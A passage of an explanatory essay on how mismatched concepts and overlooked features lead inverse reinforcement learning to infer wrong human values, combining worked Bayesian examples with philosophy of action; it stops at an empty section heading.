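# Concept mismatch as a source of error when inferring values from behavior

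## How does a machine infer values from behavior, and what does it assume about concepts?

To infer what a person values from what she does, a machine has to assume something about how she understood her situation. Often it assumes that she understood it the way the machine represents it. If she did not, this concept mismatch can make the inferred values wrong. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of someone waiting to cross a busy street who has not noticed that she is standing in the bike lane. A naive observer, who assumes she sees the lane and knows that bicycles use it, would have to conclude, oddly, that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

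Hardly anyone would make this mistake about a stranger, because people allow for what others fail to notice. Philosophers of action have studied this allowance, but Rane and colleagues point out that current methods for inferring human goals largely omit it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning in outline

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, a simple model of someone making a series of choices. The street corner can be modeled as a small one, with invented numbers. The woman has three possible *states*: on the sidewalk, on the strip of asphalt just in front of it, or on the ground after a collision. She has two *actions*, staying back and stepping forward. The *transition dynamics* give the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Here, stepping forward ends in a collision one time in ten and otherwise leaves her safely on the strip, while staying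 back keeps her on the sidewalk. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state to represent what she values: 0 for the sidewalk, 1 for the strip (it saves her a step when the light changes) and −100 for a collision. Her *policy* is the rule for what she does in each state, for instance "from the sidewalk, step forward". Realistic problems have the same parts, but they run over many steps and usually count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

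Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from the behavior and works back to the reward function. Several reward functions will usually fit. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute a probability for each candidate instead of settling on one:

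P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, P(R) is its plausibility before anyone has watched the person, and P(behavior | R) is the chance that someone with those rewards would act as she did. This last quantity has to come from a *behavioral model*, an assumption about how rewards turn into actions. One could assume that people always take the best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true reward function for good. A common and more forgiving choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

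P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to her. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and no action has probability zero. β sets how reliably she picks better actions. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action.

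Suppose a learner sees the woman step forward and models her choice with β = 1. Under the ordinary rewards above, stepping forward is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 and staying back is worth 0, so her step has a probability of about one in 9,000. Under a rival reward function that differs only in valuing a collision at +20, stepping forward is worth 2.9 and has a probability of about 95%. If the learner initially considered the rival a thousand times less likely than the ordinary rewards, this one step shifts the odds to about 8.5 to one in the rival's favor.

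The learner's arithmetic was correct, and its model of behavior allowed for mistakes. It went wrong by using the one-in-ten figure, a fact about the street that played no part in the woman's decision.

Much current work uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward function by assuming that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its total reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as the canonical basis for the reward models used in training language models. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both comparisons and demonstrations as Boltzmann choices from a set of options. The options are the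 two clips for a comparison and everything the person might have done for a demonstration.

### Where the learner's own representation comes in

The one-in-ten chance of a collision is part of the transition dynamics. Most IRL methods use the real dynamics, or the designer's best model of them, and assume that the person planned with the same ones. If the learner instead uses the woman's own estimate, zero, stepping forward is worth 1 under both reward functions. Both then predict her step with the same probability, about 73%, so the learner can't infer anything from it about how she values collisions.

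Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) make the same point about physical control in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. People act on simplified internal models of the world, and their judgments about projectiles are closer to an Aristotelian theory of impetus than to Newton's laws. A driver who skids on an icy road may have steered well for the road she thought she was on. Standard IRL does not distinguish the dynamics she assumed from the real ones, so it learns an incorrect reward function from her behavior.

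Concept mismatch can also enter less conspicuously, through the list of features. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert maximizes a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, which are measurable aspects of the situation. The algorithm is not given the weights, but the designer chooses the features, and the person may not care about all of them or may also care about others. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting confusion, in which the person bases her input on her own representation of the task but the robot interprets it as if it were based on the robot's.

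According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), tracking uncertainty does not by itself ensure that a learner will notice this problem. Methods that track it estimate which of their candidate objectives is correct but never test whether any of them is.

The learner also needs a set of options, which appears in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, because an action is evidence of preference only relative to what else the person could have done. The alternatives in a comparison are shown on the screen, but the learner has to assume them for a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may do so wrongly. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing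 a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that counts both packets among her options infers that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues also point out that a robot can more easily notice when it has left out one of a person's options than when it has added one she never considered. If she does something the robot had thought impossible, it can tell at once that its picture of her options is wrong. An added option doesn't produce this kind of contradiction, since everything she does is still something the robot thought she could do.

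The choice of where to put an error in the model is partly a matter of convenience. If someone wrongly believes a door is locked, we can model this as a false belief about what pushing it does, or as a route missing from her options. Either way, the learner goes wrong by assuming that she sees the situation as it does.

### Kinds of mismatch

In the bike lane and peanut aisle examples, the person lacks or overlooks something that the learner represents. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, add the case of someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she has full knowledge infers that she wanted something else, such as a walk. She has every concept she needs and lacks only a fact, but the error has the same form because the learner attributes to her a representation she was not acting on. Concept mismatch in the broad sense includes both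 missing concepts and missing facts.

The learner can also lack a concept that the person uses. Bobu and colleagues have a robot carry a mug of coffee, a task in which a person may care about efficiency, the angle of the mug and its distance from her belongings. Suppose the designer left out the feature for distance from her belongings. If she guides the arm in a wide arc around her laptop, the robot can explain the arc only as clumsy guidance or a preference for long routes. The true reward function is not among the robot's candidates, whereas in the example of the woman at the curb it was a candidate but the learner favored another.

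Sometimes a person and a machine divide the same situation differently, even though neither is missing anything. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) borrows an example from the history of science. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both talk about "motion", but Aristotelian physics is meant to explain changes of quality, and Newtonian physics the mechanics of projectiles. In a more everyday case, a cook might sort the food in her fridge into what she must eat tonight and what will keep, while a machine watching her sorts it into meat, dairy and vegetables.

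IRL generally has to take the sets of states and actions as known, as Skalse and Abate note, because a policy maps states to actions. If the cook divides situations differently from the machine, she will act differently in situations that the machine treats as a single state. A Boltzmann model would tend to treat that variation as noise.

### A stock of concepts and a momentary construal

A person may lack a concept or overlook it, and the two cases call for different treatment. Young children who watch the same quantity of juice poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe the tall glass holds more. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the children lacking the concept of volume. A learner that represents volume and sees a child reach for the tall glass every time might conclude that she likes tall glasses, when she actually wants more juice.

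The woman at the curb, by contrast, may well know what a bike lane is, and say so if asked, but not be using the concept now. She acts on a *construal*, the often simplified representation of a situation that a person is using at the time. Her stock of concepts is everything she could draw on to form one.

The best evidence that people work this way comes from Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. In their account, a full task contains many cause-and-effect relations, and a construal is a subset of them. A good construal maximizes how well the resulting plan works in the full task, minus a penalty for each relation included. For example, ignoring the couch makes it easier to plan a path across the living room, but the plan fails if the path runs into the couch.

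To test this, 161 participants moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view, and then rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model divided the 84 obstacles into those worth representing and those worth ignoring, and this predicted the division in people's ratings well beyond chance. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported awareness is weak evidence, so in a further experiment they asked people which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed. Some of the obstacles were far from the best route but mattered for finding it. The model predicted how accurately people remembered, and dropping it from a statistical comparison with ten rival predictors worsened the fit more than dropping any of the others. Everyone in these experiments knew what an obstacle was and could see every obstacle while planning,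 but which ones they took into account varied.

A missing concept tends to stay missing for a while, so a learner could use one estimate of the person's understanding across many observations. Reddy and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a user's internal dynamics do not change over time. But a construal can change with the task and from one moment to the next. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to driving. A driver who is overtaking may be thinking only about the car she is passing, or about the other cars on the road as well, and a test of what she knows about traffic would not reveal which.

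In Ho's framework, a construal keeps the states, actions and utilities of the full task and leaves out some of the causes. It can represent a person who overlooks the bike lane, but not one who cares about something absent from the task description or who divides the task into different states. This limit matters for everything built on the framework, including the proposal by Rane and colleagues to infer reward and construal together.

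### Perfect behavioral data

Real records of behavior are short, noisy and full of mistakes, and any of these defects can spoil an inference even without a concept mismatch. It is therefore useful to imagine data without them. Paul Christiano removes some of these defects in his "easy goal inference problem". The learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano still considers the problem wide open, because the table includes the person's mistakes without marking them as mistakes.

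A still more generous assumption is that the learner has *perfect behavioral data*, meaning unlimited, accurate records of the behavior of someone who always acts well by her own understanding. Such data may not identify a single reward function, since two reward functions can recommend exactly the same behavior, but that ambiguity would remain even if the person and the learner shared every concept. The woman at the curb could supply such data. Given what she has noticed, the strip of asphalt is the better place to wait, and a complete record of such moments would show her stepping onto it every time.

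## Can a goal be read off an action without knowing how the agent saw it?

The woman's movement at the curb can be described in several ways: she steps forward, moves onto a strip of asphalt, saves herself a step for when the light changes, and enters a bike lane. She would say she meant to do the first three, but the fourth would surprise her. An observer who wants to know her goal has to pick the right descriptions, and her movement alone doesn't show which those are. Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone tried to automate the inference.

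### One movement, many descriptions

The modern discussion begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can honestly answer that she did not know she was doing it. A man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, which he knows under the first description but not the second.

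Anscombe's longer example is a man pumping drinking water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source because the people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has told the man about the poison and said he hopes better people will take power. As the man pumps, his arm casts a shadow on a rockery and the pump clicks out a rhythm. A University of Notre Dame teaching guide, *Anscombe's Intention*, applies the "Why?" question to different descriptions of what he is doing. He can explain why he is poisoning the inhabitants by saying that he wants good people in power, but if asked why he is tapping out a rhythm, he can only say he hadn't realized he was.

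Anscombe's man at the pump would accept a series of descriptions of what he is doing, each giving the purpose of the one before. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the inhabitants. Anscombe then changes the case so that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Poisoning people is no longer one of his purposes, though they still die. We can add a third man, whom nobody told about the poison.

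A camera pointed at the pump would record the same thing in all three cases. The third man differs from the first in what he knows, while the second knows everything the first does but has a different goal. So knowing exactly how a man at the pump understood the situation might not be enough to identify his goal, but an observer who got that understanding wrong would be unlikely to identify the goal correctly.

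In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Davidson (1963) flips a switch, turns on the light, and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. These are four descriptions of one action. For Davidson, a reason for acting consists of a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it, but he has no such reason for alerting the prowler.

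An agent's belief about what a movement will do connects the desire to the movement, and a learner that leaves out the belief has trouble telling which effect the agent wanted. Suppose a machine records what happens at Davidson's house every evening, and every evening the light goes on and a prowler runs away. As long as the two always occur together, the machine can't tell from the record whether Davidson wants the light on or the prowler gone.

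Anscombe also thought that we can often say with fair certainty what someone intends just by describing what he is doing. For example, a man sawing a plank is very probably sawing it on purpose. But this works because the man and his observer would describe the scene in much the same way, and we can't assume that a machine would describe it as he does.

### Oedipus and his father

In most statements about events, we can swap one description of a person for another. If Oedipus struck a man on the road and the man was his father, then Oedipus struck his father. The swap fails after "intended to", because Oedipus intended to strike the man but did not intend to strike his father. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to make Anscombe's point that the intentional blow and the unintentional one are a single action. The swap also fails after "wanted to", because Oedipus wanted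 to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother.

A reward function cannot represent this distinction, because it gives a state the same number however the state is described. If the learner's model includes the fact that the man on the road is Oedipus's father, then Oedipus's reward for killing the man is also his reward for killing his father.

The usual fix is to attribute the difference to Oedipus's beliefs. Suppose that striking down an insolent stranger is worth 1 to him, that killing his father carries a penalty of 1,000, and that he gives probability p to the stranger being his father. The expected value of the blow is then 1 − 1,000p, so he will strike if p is below one in a thousand, and his p is practically zero. A learner that sets p to 1, because the stranger is in fact his father, can explain the blow only if the penalty is less than 1.

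In the legend, Oedipus had left home to avoid killing the king he mistakenly believed was his father. His departure looks like strong evidence against the learner's conclusion only to someone who knows he held that belief. The learner could not use this evidence because, judged by the true facts, Oedipus went to great trouble to avoid a harmless old king and then killed his father in a dispute over right of way.

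### Belief and desire together

To interpret Oedipus's behavior, the learner must also account for his beliefs. It could try to infer those beliefs from his behavior too, including what he says.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who faces a completely unknown language. In his example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She tests this by pointing at other animals and noting whether the speaker agrees. A second translator writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so everything the speaker agrees to or rejects fits both translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

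Rane and colleagues use the example to argue that a machine may speak our language without sharing our concepts, and that we should therefore look for a shared conceptual structure. The first claim follows easily enough, but the second is harder to derive from Quine, who would say that the speaker's conceptual structure is no more determinate than his words, and that people manage to understand each other anyway.

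Davidson adopted Quine's scenario and emphasized that what a speaker says depends on both what she means and what she believes. Someone who calls emeralds "blue" may mean *green* by the word and be right about emeralds, or mean *blue* and be wrong about them. An interpreter who knew either her meaning or her belief could work out the other, but he starts out knowing neither.

Davidson's interpreter begins with the *principle of charity*, the assumption that the speaker is rational and has attitudes broadly like the interpreter's own. If she says "Es regnet" when it is raining, he takes her to believe that it is raining. The aim is to make her intelligible, which sometimes means attributing a mistake to her. Charity doesn't always single out one interpretation. Davidson thought both readings of the emerald speaker were acceptable, provided that the interpreter chose one and kept to it.

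According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson held that we can't assign someone a belief from a single choice or remark, however plain, because we make sense of each belief only together with their other beliefs, their preferences, their hopes and so on.

The version closest to inverse reinforcement learning is Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*. David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what goes on inside his body. From these facts we have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Six principles constrain the answer, and two of them correspond roughly to parts of the Bayesian formula for inferring rewards:

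- The Rationalization Principle requires that what Karl does should have the highest expected utility, among the things he could have done, according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. This is a behavioral model, though one without slips.
- The Principle of Charity restricts which beliefs and desires we may ascribe in the first place, much as a prior does.

Most of the other principles concern language, for instance that Karl and his neighbors try to speak truthfully. Lewis was inclined to settle beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behavior, and to work out meanings afterwards. He settled beliefs and desires together, since neither can be determined without the other.

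He also allows that several compromises may be equally good if no interpretation satisfies all six principles perfectly, and he suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case. But he would not accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

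Lewis calls this a credo but offers no proof. Even if it were true, it would not help most learners, because they see far less than Lewis's interpreter does. Perfect behavioral data would include everything Karl did but nothing about his inner workings or what he had a chance to learn. Formal results show that behavior alone may not be enough to separate an agent's rewards from its way of planning.

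### Orwell's half-dressed soldier

Lewis hoped that every other attitude would turn out to be some pattern of belief and desire. The philosopher Frederic Schick thinks at least one further thing matters. His *Understanding Action* (1991) starts from a story George Orwell told about the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had gone out to snipe at Fascists. After a long wait, he saw a man jump out of the enemy trench and run along the parapet, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He explained that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

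The standard theory explains an action by what the person believed and wanted. Orwell had wanted to shoot Fascists, and he presumably still believed that this man was on the Fascist side. Schick's explanation is that Orwell came to see the man, and so the act of shooting him, differently. Schick calls this third factor an *understanding*, and he also uses it to explain weakness of will and several well-known puzzles about choice.

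A defender of the standard theory could reply that Orwell did acquire a new belief when he saw the trousers, and that he had always had some desire not to shoot fellow creatures. That is partly right, but seeing the trousers brought to mind something he must have known before he set out, that Fascists were human beings, so it is odd to treat this as news to him.

A machine inferring values has to represent how the agent saw the situation somehow, whether we call that a third factor or a special kind of belief. If its only relevant feature is "enemy soldier", it will treat Orwell's restraint as a slip or as a sign that he doesn't much want to shoot Fascists. If it also has a feature for clothing, it may conclude that he cares about how a soldier is dressed, and then predict that he would shoot a fully dressed man who was reading a letter from his mother.

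The case also goes beyond the construals that Ho and colleagues studied, which leave out some of the full task's causes and effects. Orwell knew what a bullet would do, and his view of the man did not depend on ignoring any of those effects.

### When are two choices the same?

Economists also ran into the problem of description. They often test whether someone's choices are consistent without asking about her reasons. One common condition is that if she picks an option from a menu, she should still pick it when some of the other options are removed.

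In his 1993 article *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen describes a guest who is offered a basket with one apple left and politely takes nothing. She would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choices break the condition that an option chosen from a larger menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. There is nothing wrong with them, though, because she is happy to take an apple but not to take the last one.

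In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would rather leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about the host from the extra option, and tea with that host is no longer what she thought she was accepting. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without considering what the person is trying to do.

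An obvious response is to describe the options more finely, so that "an apple" and "the last apple" count as different things. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) shows why this needs a limit. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because heights frighten him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would then be cowardly. His preferences form a circle. We can remove the circle by distinguishing staying home when the alternative is Rome from staying home when the alternative is the mountains. But if we may always make such distinctions, no choices will ever count as inconsistent. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them.

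This rule already contains a judgment about what is worth caring about. Hadrien Mamou defends the principle that an option's value should not depend on how someone describes it, and he rejects Schick's argument against it, but he reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks every specification of a decision problem is value-driven. The designer of a learner therefore makes the same kind of judgment when she lists its states. If the list has a state for "has an apple" and none for "took the last apple", the learner will have to treat choices made out of good manners as noise.

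### Are the descriptions idle?

One tough-minded response to this draws on the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson founded in 1938 to describe what consumers choose without assuming anything about their psychology. On a strict version of this view, a preference is just a pattern of choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a related position while keeping beliefs and desires in his account. Taking what he called the *intentional stance* toward something means treating it as a rational agent, ascribing to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and using them to predict what it will do. Dennett thought that if this works reliably, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about them.

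A person's goal seems to be whatever best predicts her behavior. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same behavior, arguing over which one is hers is a waste of time.

I think this is right about some descriptions: nobody who wants rabbits need worry that he really wants undetached rabbit-parts.

Davidson compared this kind of choice between interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade. A machine that fetched what one interpretation describes would always fetch what the other describes.

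Oedipus's case is different because two accounts of what he wants and knows predict different behavior once his information changes. On one account, he wants to strike an insolent stranger and doesn't know who the man is. On the other, he knows exactly who the man is and wants him dead. Both predict the blow. But if someone tells him on the road that this is his father, the first account predicts that he will lower his arm, and the second that he will strike anyway. Similarly, if someone tells the woman at the curb that she is standing in a bike lane, she will step back if she had overlooked it and stay put if she wanted a collision.

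A careful revealed preference theorist can accept this and count what people would do with other information as part of the pattern. Dennett can accept it even more easily, since he ascribes beliefs along with desires. But descriptions then matter on both views. The pattern that determines the goal includes much more than the recorded behavior, and a record in which nobody ever mentions the bike lane lacks the part that would distinguish the two accounts. A few occasions on which someone does mention it would help more than any number of further steps.

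The difference also matters when the machine acts. A robot that had learned the second account of Oedipus and tried to help him might find his father for him.

Changing someone's information does not always show what they value. Orwell learned little that was new when he had his change of heart, and another soldier might have truthfully reminded him that the man would be shooting at them again tomorrow. If Orwell would shoot under one true description of the act but not under another, we can infer that his view of the act matters, but not which view the machine should treat as expressing his values.

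### What charity can settle

An interpreter who doesn't know how the agent saw the situation may still hope to work it out through charity, which does rule out many explanations. Hardly anyone wants to be hit by a bicycle, so a charitable observer will look for some other explanation of the woman's step.

But charity applies to beliefs as well as desires, and here the two conflict. An observer who assumes that her beliefs are true has to attribute a bizarre desire to her, while one who assumes that she wants what people normally want has to conclude that she overlooked something. The naive observer makes the first assumption, so he is charitable about her beliefs when he should be charitable about her desires.

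Lewis saw that a crude principle of charity would go wrong in this way. His improved version says we should not ascribe to Karl beliefs that his evidence gave him no reason to hold, and should ascribe to him the errors we would have made in his place. This works well for Oedipus, who had no evidence about the stranger's identity. The woman's case is harder, because the lane may have been in plain view. A human interpreter can remember failing to notice such things, but a machine that represents everything in view has made no comparable errors, so it would need to learn how often people overlook a bike lane.

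In the street-corner example, the learner's conclusion depends on whether it assumes that the agent knew about the lane. When it assumed she did, one step was enough to turn its thousand-to-one odds against the rival rewards, under which she likes collisions, into odds in their favor. If it instead allows a one-in-ten chance that she overlooked the lane, her step has a probability of about 7% under the ordinary rewards and 93% under the rival ones. That ratio of nearly 13 is too small to overcome odds of a thousand to one, so the learner still favors the ordinary rewards by about 79 to one.

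Suppose she does the same thing on three occasions, and the learner treats each as an independent one-in-ten chance of an oversight. The ratios multiply, and the rival explanation is now favored by about two to one. If she never notices the lane, every further step multiplies the odds by nearly 13, and the learner becomes more confident that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

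## How does a concept mismatch produce a wrong value estimate from perfect data?

A complete record of what the woman at the curb does would reveal her policy, which depends on both her rewards and what she expects her actions to lead to. A learner that is wrong about what she expects can only explain the policy by changing its estimate of her rewards.

Rane and colleagues put this into the notation of inverse reinforcement learning. Write T for the real transition dynamics. Standard IRL scores a candidate reward function R by multiplying together one probability for each step it has observed:

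P(behavior | R) = Π π(a | s; R, T)

Here π(a | s; R, T) is the chance that someone with rewards R who plans with the real dynamics T takes action a in state s. But the person may have planned with her own simpler dynamics, the *construed dynamics* T̃, in which case her actions came from π(a | s; R, T̃).

With unlimited data, the learner knows her policy exactly. It then looks for the rewards that would come closest to producing that policy in someone who planned with T. Her true rewards are among the best answers if T̃ and T are the same, but other rewards may fit better if they differ. More data can't correct this because the learner already knows the policy.

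Rane and colleagues propose that the learner solve a different problem, which they call *inverse construal*:

P(R, T̃ | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The learner now scores pairs of a reward function and a set of construed dynamics, and it computes the probability of the behavior from T̃ instead of T. It judges how plausible a reward function is overall by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. The formula has barely changed, but the learner now needs a list of ways the person might have construed the situation and some idea of how likely each one is.

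### Where the construed dynamics come from

For this, Rane and colleagues turn to *value-guided construal*, the model that Ho and colleagues tested with their mazes, in which a construal is a subset of the task's causal effects. Each effect assigns a number to every possible transition, and the planner multiplies together the numbers for the effects in her construal c:

P(s′ | s, a; c) ∝ Π φᵢ(s′ | s, a), for each effect φᵢ in c

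An effect she leaves out contributes nothing to the product, so she plans as though it did not exist. The trade-off between a good plan and a simple construal then becomes

V(c) = U(plan made with c) − |c|

where U is what the plan earns in the real task and |c| is the number of effects included. Ho and colleagues assume that people choose a construal with probability proportional to exp(V(c)/α), so that better construals are more likely, and much more likely when α is small.

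If the woman at the curb leaves the bike lane out of her thinking, she steps forward, which is worth −9.1 in the real street. If she includes it, she stays back, which is worth 0, minus 1 for the extra effect. With α = 1, the model gives her about a one in 3,300 chance of overlooking the lane. Ignoring the lane would be better for her only if the penalty for thinking about it were more than 9.1.

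So the ideal version of the model predicts that she will notice the lane, which makes it hard to explain the example that Rane and colleagues use to introduce the problem. An ideal planner ignores only what she can safely ignore. Ho and colleagues offer the model as a standard to compare people against, and they leave open how anyone finds a good construal. Finding one is difficult, because she could hardly work out whether the lane is safe to ignore without thinking about it.

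*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) adds a penalty for switching from one way of representing a problem to another. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Mark Ho illustrates the idea with someone walking through a city, who can think of a building as a single large obstacle or as a network of rooms and hallways she might be able to walk through. The first is usually good enough, because people don't normally walk through someone else's home to get to work. But once she is used to thinking of buildings as obstacles, she may keep doing so even when a route through one would help her.

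To test this, the researchers gave people mazes made of notched blocks. At first the notches were useless, and people tended to ignore them. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people often kept treating the blocks as solid. A model with both costs accounted for the good routes, the bad routes and the reaction times in two online studies of 377 and 294 adults.

What people notice also depends on where things are. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data from Ho's mazes and ran a new experiment. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were aware of the ones nearest to it, even after the researchers allowed for what value-guided construal predicts. The size of this effect varied considerably from person to person.

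This suggests that a learner should not take its probabilities for T̃ from the ideal model alone. If it did, it would start out nearly certain that people notice whatever matters most to them, which is close to the assumption that caused the error.

### Alice's three trips

Rane and colleagues illustrate the argument with a story about Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She can go to a family bakery, which has delicious coffee and her favorite pastry, or to a fast food restaurant, where she has to wait in line and pay too much for coffee that is only decent. If she thinks she can reach both, she always goes to the bakery, however far it is. She could cut through some of the city's buildings, which are unlocked, but she treats every building as solid. In the original version of the story she does not know that they are unlocked, and in the 2024 conference paper by Rane and colleagues she has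 not noticed, but the difference does not affect the calculation.

Suppose a learner watches Alice in three cities. In the first (the open city), the bakery is on the street. In the other two (the closed cities), it is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. The fast food restaurant is on the street in all three. She goes to the bakery in the open city and to the fast food restaurant in both closed cities.

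Alice makes no mistakes by her own lights, but the learner doesn't know that, so it allows for some. It assumes that when a person thinks both places are within reach, she goes to her favorite with probability 0.9. If she thinks only one is within reach, she goes there for certain. Before it sees any trips, the learner considers the two preferences equally likely, and it also considers it equally likely that she notices the unlocked buildings and that she overlooks them. That gives four hypotheses:

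| What Alice prefers | Unlocked buildings | Bakery in the open city | Fast food in closed city 1 | Fast food in closed city 2 | All three trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Notices | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Bakery | Overlooks | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fast food | Notices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Fast food | Overlooks | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A standard IRL learner, here called the reward-only learner, uses the real dynamics, in which Alice can walk through the unlocked buildings. It therefore considers only the two rows in which she notices them, and its probability that she prefers fast food is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.90. This probability is high because, on that assumption, she could have gone to the bakery three times and went only once.

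A learner that uses inverse construal considers all four rows. Its probability that she prefers the bakery is (0.009 + 0.9) / 1.09 = 0.83. It also infers, with a probability of about 0.92, that she overlooks the unlocked buildings, because if she prefers the bakery and overlooks those buildings, all three trips can be explained without a single slip.

The mistake would matter as soon as the reward-only learner tried to help Alice. A robot guide that knew every unlocked door in the city but had wrongly concluded that she prefers fast food could lead her past the bakery.

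### Why more data makes it worse

More trips of the same kind make the reward-only learner's error worse. Suppose Alice makes the same three trips five times. Each round of three multiplies the learner's odds in favor of fast food by nine, so after five rounds they are 9⁵, or about 59,000 to one. The joint learner favors the bakery by about 44,000 to one after the same fifteen trips.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general result of this kind in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. The observations are independent and come from a true distribution that may not be among the learner's candidates. Under certain conditions on the candidates and their prior probabilities, the learner's belief concentrates near the candidate closest to the truth. The closest candidate is the one with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio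 of an observation's true probability to its probability under the candidate, averaged over the true distribution.

Alice does the same thing in every round of three trips, so if we count a round as one observation, the true probability of what she does is 1. The divergence is −ln 0.081, or about 2.5, for the hypothesis that she notices the doors and prefers fast food, and −ln 0.009, or about 4.7, for the hypothesis that she notices them and prefers the bakery. The first divergence is smaller, so the reward-only learner converges on that hypothesis. The true explanation has a divergence of only about 0.1, but it isn't one of the reward-only learner's hypotheses.

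"Closest to the truth" therefore refers to predictions, and a hypothesis can predict better than its rival while being further from the truth about what Alice wants. The learner's confidence reflects only how much worse the rival predicts. Here the winner also predicts poorly. It predicts that Alice will usually get fast food in the open city, but she has gone to the bakery there five times out of five, which should happen once in 100,000 tries if the hypothesis is true. A learner that checked its favorite hypothesis against the data would notice the problem, but Bayes' formula alone does not include this check.

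The learner could estimate from the data how reliably Alice follows her preferences, instead of assuming the figure of 0.9, but this would only slow the error. The best-fitting explanation is then that she prefers fast food and acts on that preference two times in three. If the learner assumes she prefers the bakery, the best explanation is that she chooses at random, which fits slightly worse. The odds against the bakery therefore still grow with each round, by a factor of about 1.2 instead of nine.

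In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, confidence builds in much the same way from a different false assumption. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. The learner assumes that people act optimally apart from some unknown amount of noise. An optimal person who cared about the task would do it on the first day, so after six days of waiting the learner is very confident that she doesn't care. When she finally does the task, the learner's estimate moves most of the way back to its starting point, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident of the wrong answer.

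Unlike the procrastinator, Alice will do nothing that lowers the learner's confidence as long as she overlooks the doors.

### What the joint learner has to assume

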